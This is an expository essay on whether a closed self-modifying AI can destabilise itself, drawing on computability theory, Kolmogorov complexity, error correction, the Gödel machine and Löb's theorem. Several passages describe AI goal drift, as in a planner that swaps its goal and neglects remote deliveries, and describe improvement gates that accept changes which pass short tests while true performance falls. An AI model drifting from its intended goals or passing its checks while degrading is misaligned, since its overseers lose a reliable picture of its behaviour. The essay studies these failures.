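# Whether an isolated self-modifying AI can become unstable through its own processes

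## What the question asks

A self-modifying AI system is a program that can change the code, goals, rules of inference or learned parameters that govern its later behaviour. Programs that alter their own instructions are as old as the electronic computer, and in recent years researchers have built AI agents that edit their own source code, prompts and training procedures to perform better. These agents usually receive outside input, such as data, corrections from people and test scores for their changes. The question here is whether a system that starts with a correct program and keeps rewriting itself without any further input can still become incoherent or unstable, and if so, how.

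An isolated self-modifying AI may become unstable without any outside disturbance if its starting state contains a small error that its own processes amplify. This runs against the intuition that a machine can only do what its programmers told it to do, so if they told it the right things, trouble has to come from outside. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed the first half of that intuition, which he took from the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, and used an atomic pile as a comparison. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance may grow until it destroys the pile. Turing was asking whether a machine could produce more ideas than people put into it, but the comparison also applies to stability, with the initial error in place of the neutron. Whether the error dies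 away or grows depends on the system, just as the effect of the neutron depends on the size of the pile.

### How a program rewrites itself

A computer's memory holds numbers. Some stand for data, such as a price or a letter of text, and others for instructions, such as "add 1". An interpreter, which may be the processor itself or another program, repeatedly fetches the number at the next address and carries out the instruction it stands for. Suppose address 17 holds the code for "add 1", and an earlier instruction overwrites it with the code for "subtract 1". When the interpreter next reaches address 17, it subtracts, because it runs whatever the memory holds at that moment.

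Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, trace the idea to Turing's work of 1936 and show that it arrived in stages. From 1948 the American computer ENIAC took its instructions from racks of switches that operators set by hand, so a running program could read its instructions but not alter them. Turing's universal machine of 1936, a design on paper, went further by marking its own instructions, though it then removed the marks. Two designs of 1945, one by Turing and one by John von Neumann, let a running program turn one instruction into another. By 1959 a textbook mentioned this as an ordinary facility.

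Turing raised an apparent paradox about self-modification. If a machine's rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can they change? He answered that the rules that change are of a more limited kind, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In a stored-program computer, the interpreter's rules stay the same while the program it interprets changes.

If nothing enters a self-modifying system from outside, its interpreter and the starting contents of its memory together determine everything it does later, including every rewrite of itself. An isolated program that becomes unstable in its thousandth version was therefore always going to do so, even though nobody had worked this out from its starting state.

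### What the system can change

Self-modification means a change a system makes to the code, goals, rules of inference or learned parameters that will govern its later behaviour. For example, a program that plans parcel deliveries might change its policy, the rule that chooses its action in each situation, so that it serves the farthest address first. It might change its goal from few late parcels to low fuel use. If it reasons by explicit logic, it might adopt a new rule of inference. If it has learned to predict traffic, it might adjust the numerical parameters it learned. It might also rewrite the procedure that proposes and approves these changes. This is the deepest case, because every later change then passes through the new procedure.

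These targets overlap in their effects. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) separates changes to an agent's policy from changes to its utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events so that the agent can rank its options, but notes that both kinds ultimately change what the agent will later do. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) distinguishes more kinds of change for learning systems: changes to the update rules, the set of hypotheses the system can represent, its architecture, the computing substrate it runs on, or the layer that selects and approves edits.

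A chess program that moves a bishop has changed its state but not how it plays, so it has not modified itself. Koch (2026) makes this point in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* and adds that whether a change counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When engineers fine-tune a language model, something outside the model changes its parameters, so the model has not modified itself. If the boundary includes both the model and a training program that the model starts, the same change may count as self-modification. Anyone who asks whether an isolated system can become unstable has to fix that boundary first, or what counts as outside the system will change during the argument.

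Most existing self-improving systems cannot change every part of the process that improves them. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, found that self-improving agents relied mainly on fixed improvement loops designed by people. Koch notes that even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself, keeps selection criteria set by its designers. Such systems provide only indirect evidence about an isolated self-modifying AI.

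### What "no external inputs" excludes

A closed system receives no data, correction or test results from outside once it has started. The phrase "no external inputs" is ambiguous, because several different things can enter a running program.

An AI system is no longer isolated once it receives outside input. This includes observations, such as sensor readings, web pages, new training examples and even the time of day if the program reads a clock. It also includes human correction, such as a rating, a bug report or a switch-off. Test results count as outside input if they come from somebody else's benchmark, but not if the program runs its new versions against tests that the designers put into memory at the start, because those results follow from what was already there.

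Random bits are a borderline case of outside input. Turing recommended including a random element in a learning machine because random search can be faster than trying every candidate in order. A program can get the same effect from a pseudo-random generator, which computes an irregular-looking sequence from a stored starting number, while remaining closed and fully determined. A physical noise source does send data in, but the noise carries no information about whether the system is right or wrong, so it cannot serve as a correction. Results about learners that sample at random therefore apply to the closed case with little change.

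The question should exclude hardware faults. A stray particle that flips a bit in memory is an outside cause, and nobody doubts that a damaged program can misbehave. Rounding errors should count, because a computer that stores one third to sixteen decimal places is working as its designers specified, and the small error comes from the system's own processes.

A closed system can still contain a fixed checker, a component present from the start that the system cannot rewrite and whose results do not depend on the system's own judgment. The standard example is a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. A simpler example is a code interpreter that rejects malformed programs. The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is built around a check of this kind. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports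 that the machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

A system with a built-in checker is still isolated, even though the checker contains its designers' judgement. So does every other line of the starting program, and if that counted as input, no system would be isolated. Information is an input only if it arrives from outside after the system starts running. The checker's verdict on a proposed change follows from the change and from rules that were there at the start, so it adds no outside information. For the same reason, the checker cannot catch errors that only outside information would reveal. A proof checker can confirm that a bridge is safe if its steel has a certain strength, but it cannot find out that the steel has rusted.

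This definition depends largely on the words "cannot rewrite". Koch observes that any definite judgement about a change needs some criterion that stays fixed during the judgement, though a later change may target that same criterion. A criterion that stays fixed only during one judgement is not a fixed checker, and it gives no assurance about the version after next.

### Four kinds of instability

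"Unstable" covers at least four different failures, and a system can suffer one of them without the others.

The AI's reasoning may come to contain a contradiction. Suppose a program holds that if it rained, the street is wet. It also holds that the street is wet and that it did not rain (somebody washed a car). To save time, it adopts a new rule that lets it infer the condition of any conditional from its consequence. It now derives that it rained, which contradicts what it already held. Logicians call a set of axioms and rules consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, so the program can no longer use proofs to find out what is true.

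The system's goals may change. Counting late parcels is slow, so the delivery planner replaces the goal of reducing them with that of reducing total distance driven, because the two measures had always risen and fallen together. Later versions consistently pursue short routes and leave the remote villages until last. A gradual change that no single step was meant to produce is usually called drift, a term also applied to beliefs and behaviour.

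The AI's behaviour may break down in a crash, an endless loop or a growing oscillation. For example, a program that tidies its own code might remove a counter that looks redundant. If a loop elsewhere needed that counter to stop, it would then run for ever.

Finally, a learner may lose variety or accuracy. For example, a program might start with a list of 100 equally common words, write a 100-word text by drawing from the list at random, and then replace the list with a count of the words in that text. On average, about 37 of the original words don't appear in the first text. The program can't recover them because it draws only from its current list, so later rounds can shorten the list but not lengthen it. Researchers call the corresponding decline in generative models "model collapse."

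### Two senses of "free of bugs"

"Free of bugs" can mean that every instruction in a program runs as written, with no faults in the processor, memory or interpreter. It can also mean that the program meets its specification, the statement of what its users want from it. For a self-modifying program, this second meaning requires that every later version meet the specification, as well as the version the designers inspected.

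A program can run exactly as written and still produce the wrong result, even if it never edits its own code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a program that must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill and can reason about its own source code. The program looks for a proof that taking the five would bring more than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always finds such a proof, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, and ends up with five dollars less than it could have had. The program executes every instruction correctly, and the proof contains no error. The proof relies on the statement "if the program takes the ten, it gets nothing", which is true because the program does not take the ten, and in logic any conditional with a false first half is true.

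Self-modification makes a system harder to assess because an inspection covers only one version. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) criticize safety work for usually auditing the current policy, when long-run safety depends on the learner that exists after the modifications and will produce all future policies. They are concerned with systems that people still hope to correct. The gap between the audited version and its successors matters more in a closed system, where nobody will make corrections.

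How hard the question is depends on what "free of bugs" means. If it means that every later version meets a specification that rules out instability, then instability is impossible by definition. If it means only that the instructions run as written, a few lines of code are enough to show that an isolated program can become unstable. The difficult case is in between, where the first version is correct and everything runs as written, but it is unclear whether the later versions must be correct too.

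### A program that corrects itself

Take a program with a single adjustable number in its code, the setting, which ought to equal 5. The target is in memory from the start, so the program needs no outside data. In each round it subtracts the target from the setting to get the error, multiplies the error by a fixed number *g*, the gain, and overwrites the setting with the old value less that product. In symbols, if *e* is the error now, the next error is

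*e* − *g e* = (1 − *g*) *e*.

After *n* rounds, the error is (1 − *g*)ⁿ times the initial error. If the setting starts at 6, the initial error is 1.

| Round | Error with *g* = 0.5 | Error with *g* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −1.331 |
| 10 | about 0.001 | about 2.6 |

The program converges on its target when the gain is 0.5, but when the gain is 2.1 it overshoots in every round, so the error changes sign and grows by a tenth each time. The two programs differ only in this constant, and both run their code correctly.

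A program can also reach a gain of 2.1 through its own changes, even if it starts with the good gain of 0.5. Suppose it follows a rule that looks sensible, raising the gain by 0.2 whenever the last round made the error smaller. The gain climbs through 0.7 and 0.9, and after four rounds the error is down to 0.0015 in size. The error continues to shrink, more and more slowly, while the gain rises to 1.9. Because the error shrinks in that round too, the rule raises the gain to 2.1. From then on the error grows, so the rule leaves the gain at 2.1. An inspector who required the error never to exceed its starting size of 1 would pass this program for a hundred rounds and fail it at the hundred and first.

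In this example, the error shrinks whenever the gain lies strictly between 0 and 2, so a fixed checker that rejects any gain outside a range such as 0.1 to 1.9 keeps the program stable permanently. The gain staying within that range is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves. The checker can enforce it without outside information. School algebra is enough to find the safe range because the program consists of one number and one line of arithmetic. No such calculation exists for programs in general, because the question of how an arbitrary program will behave is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case.

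## What computability theory says

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot work out, usually assuming unlimited time and memory. Its results apply equally to self-modifying programs.

### One rule from start to finish

Write *s*(*t*) for the complete contents of a computer's memory after *t* steps, including the program's own code and a record of which instruction comes next. The interpreter turns each such state into exactly one next state. If *F* stands for that operation and nothing comes in from outside, then

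*s*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*s*(*t*)),

so *F* and the starting state *s*(0) settle every later state. A rewrite changes *s* and leaves *F* as it was.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), went further. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he argued that no isolated machine strictly organises itself. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, restates the argument. Ashby defined a system's organisation as the rule that takes present states into future ones, so a self-organising system would have to change that rule. If the rule varies with the machine's own state, a single larger rule covers all the cases and never varies. If an outside signal changes the rule, the machine isn't organising itself, and counting the signal's source as part of the system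 again gives one unchanging rule. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby's conclusion that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense."

Machines can still appear to reorganise themselves. *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (Ashby, 1947) addressed the widespread view that a fully determined machine could not spontaneously change its internal organisation. According to Shalizi's page, Ashby showed how such a change can appear when some variables stay constant for long periods and then jump. The self-correcting program with the adjustable gain is an example. To someone who watches only the program's error, the law governing the error seems to change whenever the gain does, although one rule governs both the error and the gain.

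Ashby's argument depends on his definition of organisation, so it can't show whether rewriting is safe or dangerous. It does show that a closed program that rewrites itself poses the same kind of problem as a program that never edits itself. In both cases, we have to find out where a fixed rule leads from a given starting state.

A machine with limited memory must eventually repeat itself. *N* bits have 2^*N* possible states, so some state must repeat within 2^*N* steps. Because a state always leads to the same next state, the machine then repeats the same cycle for ever. Three bits, for example, can hold the numbers 0 to 7. If the rule is to square the number, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 8, a machine starting at 0 goes to 1, 2, 5 and back to 2, then keeps alternating between 5 and 2.

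Some self-rewriting programs settle into a harmless cycle of length one, which means they stop changing. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time and 3% the second, and stop changing after a few more rounds. But a program stuck in an empty loop has also settled. Ashby held that every isolated machine of this kind moves towards equilibrium and thereby "performs the corresponding act of selection" (quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web). The machine selects the states that its own rule leaves unchanged, whether or not anyone would want them. Shalizi calls the claim about equilibrium an overstatement, because some chaotic physical systems wander indefinitely. A finite digital machine cannot wander indefinitely,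 if a cycle counts as an equilibrium.

The bound of 2^*N* steps is useless in practice. A hundred bits, enough to store a dozen letters of text, have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states. At a billion steps a second, a machine would need 40 trillion years to pass through them all, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. For a gigabyte of memory, the number of states has 2.4 billion digits. A machine of that size may break down and recover repeatedly, for longer than anyone could observe, before it repeats a state. Results that assume unlimited memory are therefore a better guide to its behaviour than the fact that it must eventually cycle.

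### Why no general test exists

No general procedure can decide whether a self-rewriting program will ever break. The proof uses programs built so that whether they break depends on a question already known to have no general solution.

For any program *P* that needs no input, we can build a program *R* that can rewrite its own code. *R* contains a routine that plans deliveries and a simulator that runs *P* one step at a time. In each round, *R* plans a day's deliveries and then simulates one more step of *P*. If *P* halts at that step, *R* overwrites its planning routine with zeros; otherwise, it starts the next round. So *R* corrupts itself if and only if *P* halts.

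Suppose a procedure could always tell correctly, for any closed self-rewriter, whether it would ever corrupt itself. We could then find out whether *P* halts by mechanically building *R* and applying the procedure to it. But no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it halts, a result that goes back to Turing's work of 1936. The procedure for self-rewriters therefore can't exist.

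The halting result has a short proof. If a procedure *H* could always predict correctly whether a program halts, we could write a program that obtains its own code, applies *H* to it and does the opposite of the prediction, looping for ever if *H* predicts that it halts and stopping if *H* predicts that it runs for ever. *H* would then be wrong about that program. The proof requires a program to contain its own complete code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses quines, which are programs that print their own source, to explain how this is possible without an endless series of nested copies. A quine stores a template as data, and the rest of its code fills the gap in the template with the template itself. Kleene's recursion theorem generalises this technique. For any mechanical way of transforming programs, there is a program that behaves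 exactly like its own transformed version.

*R* contains an instruction to destroy its planning routine, but the instruction runs only if *P* halts, so its presence doesn't mean that *R* will break. If *P* never halts, *R* plans deliveries correctly forever. Suppose *P* searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. An inspector could understand every line of this *R* and would still have to settle the conjecture to know whether it will break.

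If *R* is going to break, running it for long enough will reveal this, but no run of any length can establish that it never breaks. The same holds if the system examines itself. Zhang and colleagues show that a program can simulate its own code for a set number of steps. They need the limit because an unlimited simulation might never finish. The simulation can detect a breakdown within those steps but provides no information about later ones.

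Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to behaviour in general. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers whether a program gives a correct route for every list of addresses, but not whether it contains fewer than a thousand instructions, which is a property of the program's text and can be checked by counting. Yampolskiy sees the theorem as an obstacle to a system that searches through arbitrary programs for a better version of itself, but grants that programs designed with a specific goal in mind escape it.

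*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this mathematics to a gate, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. The paper proves that any gate that always reaches a verdict must accept some change that doesn't improve the system or reject some change that does. In the simplest case, a program is good if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and the current version outputs 0. The proposed version runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Either verdict is therefore wrong, because the change is an improvement only if the gate rejects it.

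Moser and colleagues show that a gate fails even at the easier task of finding one improvement in any list that contains one. A randomized gate that may err up to a third of the time also fails, because an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of coin tosses and adopt the more probable verdict. Hiding the gate's code prevents the part that proposes changes from building the troublesome candidate on purpose, but the candidate still exists. The theorem does not apply to gates that consult a person, but a closed system has no person to consult. Moser and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results. The results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible proposal, but they don't establish how often a real system would encounter a proposal that defeats its gate.

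Software engineers met a related difficulty when they tried to replace parts of a program without shutting it down. The new code has to take over the old code's data. If the old version stored distances in miles and the new one reads them as kilometres, each version is correct by itself, but the running program misreads the stored distances after the switch. Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, defined in general terms when such a change is valid and proved that validity is undecidable. They also found conditions that guarantee validity for programs in a procedural language, one in which a program consists of step-by-step procedures. A system that rewrites itself while running makes changes of this kind without an engineer, so it faces the same hazard even if every version is correct by itself.

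### What a fixed checker can still guarantee

Undecidability rules out only a single test that works for all programs, which is why the conditions that Gupta and colleagues found are possible. Many individual programs are easy to prove stable. Suppose the designers of *R* add a fixed checker that blocks any write to the part of memory that holds the planning routine. *R* can then never corrupt that routine, whatever *P* does, so nobody needs to find out whether *P* halts. The routine's intactness is an invariant, which means that no permitted step changes it.

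Blocking all changes also blocks improvements, so a designer may prefer a looser invariant. Suppose the planner stores its route as a list of addresses and can propose any new list, but the checker accepts only lists that contain every address exactly once. The check takes one pass through the list. After a million rewrites the route will still include every address, and we can prove this without predicting which routes the planner will try. The route may be extremely long, though, because the invariant doesn't limit the distance travelled.

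Yampolskiy left open whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its encoded goals and verification code, must stay the same across generations, as certain stretches of DNA do across related species. He suspected that re-proving the safety of slightly modified code would be easier than proving the safety of entirely new code. In the extreme case, every permitted edit preserves an invariant, so one proof covers all later versions. But a checker that enforces such an invariant also rejects harmless and useful changes. According to Moser and colleagues, even a checker that accepts any change with a valid proof of improvement must miss infinitely many improvements.

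A time limit is another way to obtain a guarantee. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that runs each of a finite number of candidates for at most *T* steps and judges them only by what they do in that time. Such a gate can always be right about behavior within the limit. The candidate that runs the gate inside itself no longer prevents this, because the gate takes more than *T* steps to run, so the candidate can't finish in time.

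This guarantee doesn't prevent drift. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of versions in which every change raises the score within the time limit and lowers the true score. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

| Version | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved given enough time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first version solves every task, but too slowly to finish within the gate's time limit. Each change lets the system solve one task quickly but leaves it unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. The gate's tests end before slow answers arrive, so they detect only the gain. This happens without any attempt to trick the gate, and with the gate and every version following their code. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically re-testing with a larger limit. Designers could build that into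 a closed system before it starts, but it is an open problem how quickly the true score can fall when proposals adapt to the re-testing schedule.

### How much information a closed system can gain

Fixed rules also limit how much information a closed system can gain. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since there is no shorter way to produce it than to store it. For a closed deterministic system,

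*K*(state at *t*) ≤ *K*(start) + *K*(*t*) + O(1).

The proof uses a program that contains the shortest description of the starting state, the shortest description of the number *t*, and a copy of the interpreter. The program rebuilds the starting state, runs the interpreter for *t* steps and prints the result. Its length is an upper limit on the complexity of the state after *t* steps. The O(1) term is the combined length of the interpreter and the few instructions that join the parts, which doesn't depend on *t*.

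After a trillion steps of rewriting itself, the system's complexity can exceed that of its starting state by only about 40 bits (enough for five letters of text) plus overhead. It takes 40 bits to record the number of steps, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹².

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney used this reasoning to argue that self-improvement without outside information is severely limited. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents get no outside information on how to improve and no external test selects among them. He later supplied one. According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney considered a chain of programs in which each outputs a better one, and proved that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Running the chain from the first program produces the *n*th, so the only extra information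 needed is the number *n*. Yampolskiy infers that very little knowledge could be gained this way in practice.

The mathematics is right, but complexity is a poor measure of skill. In noughts and crosses, a program that starts with only the rules can play against itself and keep a table of how good each position is. It marks finished games as won, drawn or lost, then works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. The finished table covers 5,478 positions and lets the program play without ever losing. Yet the table contains almost no information beyond the rules, because a short program can regenerate it from them. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in a similar way on a larger scale, by playing against itself from the rules alone.

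The measure does not capture this gain because it leaves out running time. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a machine may be able to simulate any machine it could build, but the one it builds may run much faster. The same reply applies to an argument that Yampolskiy offers as a possible disproof of self-improvement. According to that argument, if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, it could already solve that problem, so the rewrite adds nothing. This is true if the program has unlimited time, but when time is limited, the rewritten program may solve a problem that the original could not finish in time.

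The bound does prevent a closed system from learning facts about the world that don't follow from its starting state, such as next week's weather or the habits of a particular opponent. The data processing inequality sets a similar limit in terms of probability. A closed system that starts with a false belief about the weather can correct that belief only if it conflicts with something already in the system's memory.

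Complexity can rise by no more than a few dozen bits, but it can fall by any amount, because many different states can lead to the same next state. A closed self-rewriter can therefore lose information permanently. When *R* fills its planning routine with zeros, for example, the result is the same for every routine of that length, so nothing inside the system can restore the original unless a copy exists elsewhere in memory.

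### How mistakes add up

Yampolskiy suggested that a program that starts without errors could become unreliable. Mistakes that don't hurt performance are very hard to detect, so they may accumulate over generations, as mutations do in living things. Eventually, enough of them could cause faulty behaviour, bad judgements about later versions or complete breakdown. He supported this with the comparison to biology but gave no model or measurements.

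If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a harmful mistake, and nothing repairs the damage, the chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 10,000 rewrites it is about 1 in 22,000. For any constant chance of failure, however small, the chance of survival approaches zero as the rewrites continue.

The outcome can be different if the system becomes more reliable as it goes. Let the chance of a harmful mistake at rewrite *t* be 1/(*t* + 1)², which is 25% at the first rewrite, 11% at the second and about one in a million at the thousandth. The chance of surviving the first *n* rewrites is then

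(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) ⋯ (1 − 1/(*n* + 1)²) = (*n* + 2) / (2(*n* + 1)).

The probability that such a system has made no harmful mistake is 75% after one rewrite and 55% after ten, and it never falls below 50%. Half of such systems would keep rewriting themselves forever without making one.

Even if the chance of failure falls with each rewrite, the system will eventually fail if it falls too slowly. If the chance is 1/(*t* + 1) at rewrite *t*, the chance of surviving *n* rewrites is 1/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.1% after 1,000 rewrites and tends to zero. A system has some chance of lasting for ever only if the sum of its chances of failure over infinitely many rewrites is finite. An invariant that a fixed checker enforces meets this condition for the property it covers, because the chance of violating it is zero at every rewrite.

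In a deterministic closed system, these percentages describe an observer's uncertainty, because each rewrite either will or won't do harm. Independence is also a doubtful assumption for a system that judges its own changes. If a mistake damages the part that evaluates later versions, further mistakes become more likely, which is the danger Yampolskiy had in mind. But early rewrites could also improve that part, making later mistakes rarer. We can't tell from arithmetic alone which effect is stronger in a given design.

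### Hardware faults and error correction

Hardware faults are the one kind of input that designers cannot shut out of a real computer. They fall outside the question of whether a program can destabilise itself, but anyone who wants a closed system to last must still deal with them.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that digital error correction can almost eliminate small faults of this kind. The essay is about whether institutions run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. The basic technique of error correction is to store several copies of each bit and take a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the vote has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Each further pair of copies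 cuts the risk by a similar factor. More efficient codes can make errors in long messages as rare as one likes while increasing storage by only a constant factor.

Computation also needs protection, because a single wrong intermediate result can spoil everything that follows. Forethought's essay describes splitting a computation into parts, running each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. To keep the overall risk constant, protecting a computation of *w* operations takes a total number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which remains manageable even when *w* is huge. The method assumes that the machine works with discrete numbers and that faults strike different copies independently. A meteor could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the essay also recommends keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. It concludes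 that errors would be extremely unlikely to corrupt stored goals even over millions or billions of years.

None of this prevents changes that a program makes by running correctly. If three computers run *R* and compare results after every step, and *P* halts, all three overwrite the planning routine at the same step, so the comparison finds no error. Forethought acknowledges that error correction keeps data intact and programs running as written, but doesn't prevent unpredictable changes that arise when a program processes data correctly. The essay's main concern here is that an AI system's values may shift as it learns about the world, especially if its goals aren't separate from the rest of its thinking. A closed system avoids much of that risk because it learns nothing from outside, but it can still change its goals by rewriting them.

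Forethought's remedies for such drift include restarting an unchanged copy of the original system for important decisions, having less-changed systems supervise those that have learned more, and taking a majority vote among copies with different histories. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the unwanted internal sources of drift, but acknowledges having no argument that identifies and excludes them all. For an AI that rewrites itself, restarting the original works only if later versions can't overwrite the stored copy or the instruction to consult it.

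## What logic says about rewriting one's own rules

A self-modifying system could require a mathematical proof before accepting any change to itself. A valid proof from true axioms never needs revising, so this looks like the strictest safeguard a closed system could have. Results in logic show how much protection it gives, and they include the clearest example of a sound reasoner becoming incoherent after a single rewrite that seemed sensible.

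### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine normally exchanges signals with an environment, but in one example it is almost isolated. It receives a map at the start and no further input except a final reward. It has a fixed time to find a short round trip through every place on the map, and its reward is 1 divided by the length of the best route it finds.

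The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One works on the task, here by looking for routes. The other, the proof searcher, writes candidate replacements for the machine's software and looks for proofs about them. The proofs start from axioms stored in memory, which describe how each instruction changes the memory, what the memory held at the start (including the machine's own code), what resources each operation uses, and what utility the machine should maximise. They also cover ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. The searcher can extend a proof only by copying in an axiom, applying a stored rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of part of the memory.

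Reading the machine's memory to record it can change its contents. The processor's pointer to the next instruction, for example, moves many times before the reading routine finishes, so the machine could record a false statement about itself. Schmidhuber therefore adds a routine that does not read any part of the memory that might change during the reading.

The machine switches to a candidate only after proving a statement of the form

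*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*),

where *u* is the expected utility of everything that follows. It then waits until time *t* and hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different candidate. A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching, so the utility of not switching already includes the value of anything better the search would find. Schmidhuber responds similarly to the worry that later rewrites might be destructive, because *u* also includes the effects of every rewrite that follows the switch.

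"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the machine makes only the changes it can prove are improvements. Schmidhuber grants that for some tasks it will never find such a proof. It then keeps its original software forever, which is stable but no better than what the designers wrote.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. It also does not give the machine a permanent proof checker, since Schmidhuber stresses that all of the software can be modified. The machine needs a proof before it makes its next rewrite, but that rewrite may remove the requirement, so a single proof may have to cover everything that all later versions do. Whether a system can supply such a proof depends on what it can prove about its own reasoning.

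### What a system cannot prove about itself

Let *S* be a set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. We can encode every statement and proof as a number. Checking a proof is then a calculation, so *S* can express claims about its own proofs. □*P* means "*S* proves *P*", which in arithmetic is the claim that some number encodes a proof of *P*. An inconsistent system proves everything, including 0 = 1, so we can write the statement that *S* is consistent as ¬□(0 = 1), where ¬ means "not".

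Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he published in 1931, says:

if *S* is consistent, then *S* does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a more general result. It concerns the statement □*P* → *P*, "if *S* proves *P*, then *P*". People who rely on *S* take this for granted for every *P*, so one might expect *S* to prove it. Löb's theorem says:

if *S* proves □*P* → *P*, then *S* proves *P*.

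*S* can also prove this about itself, which in symbols is □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*. A consistent system can prove that *P* is true if it proves *P* only when it does prove *P*. Gödel's theorem is the case where *P* is 0 = 1. Then □*P* → *P* is equivalent to the statement that *S* does not prove 0 = 1, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *S* proves this sentence, then *P*". Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can contain its own complete code.

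| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □*P* → *P* | Assumption |
| 2 | *L* ↔ (□*L* → *P*) | The way we built *L* |
| 3 | □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*) | By line 2, a proof of *L* gives a proof of □*L* → *P* |
| 4 | □*L* → □□*L* | *S* can check a proof of *L* and so prove that one exists |
| 5 | □*L* → □*P* | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □*L* → *P* | Lines 5 and 1 |
| 7 | *L* | Lines 6 and 2 |
| 8 | □*L* | Lines 1 to 7 are a proof of *L* |
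| 9 | *P* | Lines 6 and 8 |

### One rewrite that breaks a sound reasoner

Suppose a program reasons with a sound system *S* and keeps its axioms in a file. It often finds that a proof must exist but would take too long to write out. To save time, it adds for every statement *P* the axiom "if there is a proof of *P* from the axioms in the file, then *P*". The result depends on whether "the file" means the original file or the one that includes the new axioms.

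If the added axioms refer to a saved copy of the old file, the change is safe. *S* proves only true statements, so every added axiom is true and the new system is also sound. The new system is stronger because it proves that *S* is consistent, which *S* itself cannot prove.

If they refer to the live file, which now also contains the new axioms, the program has become inconsistent. Let *T* be the new system and let □ mean "*T* proves". *T* has □*P* → *P* as an axiom for every *P*, so line 1 of the table is no longer an assumption, and the remaining lines prove *P*. *T* therefore proves every statement, including 0 = 1 and the claim that any given delivery route is the shortest, although the program could prove only truths before the change.

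The program started with no false axioms, ran every instruction as written, and received nothing from outside. A correct start is therefore not enough to keep a closed self-modifier coherent. But the failure requires one particular kind of rewrite, which a fixed checker can exclude. For example, the checker could accept a new axiom only if it fits a template that names a saved earlier file. Each new axiom is then true if the earlier system was sound, so a system that starts sound stays sound.

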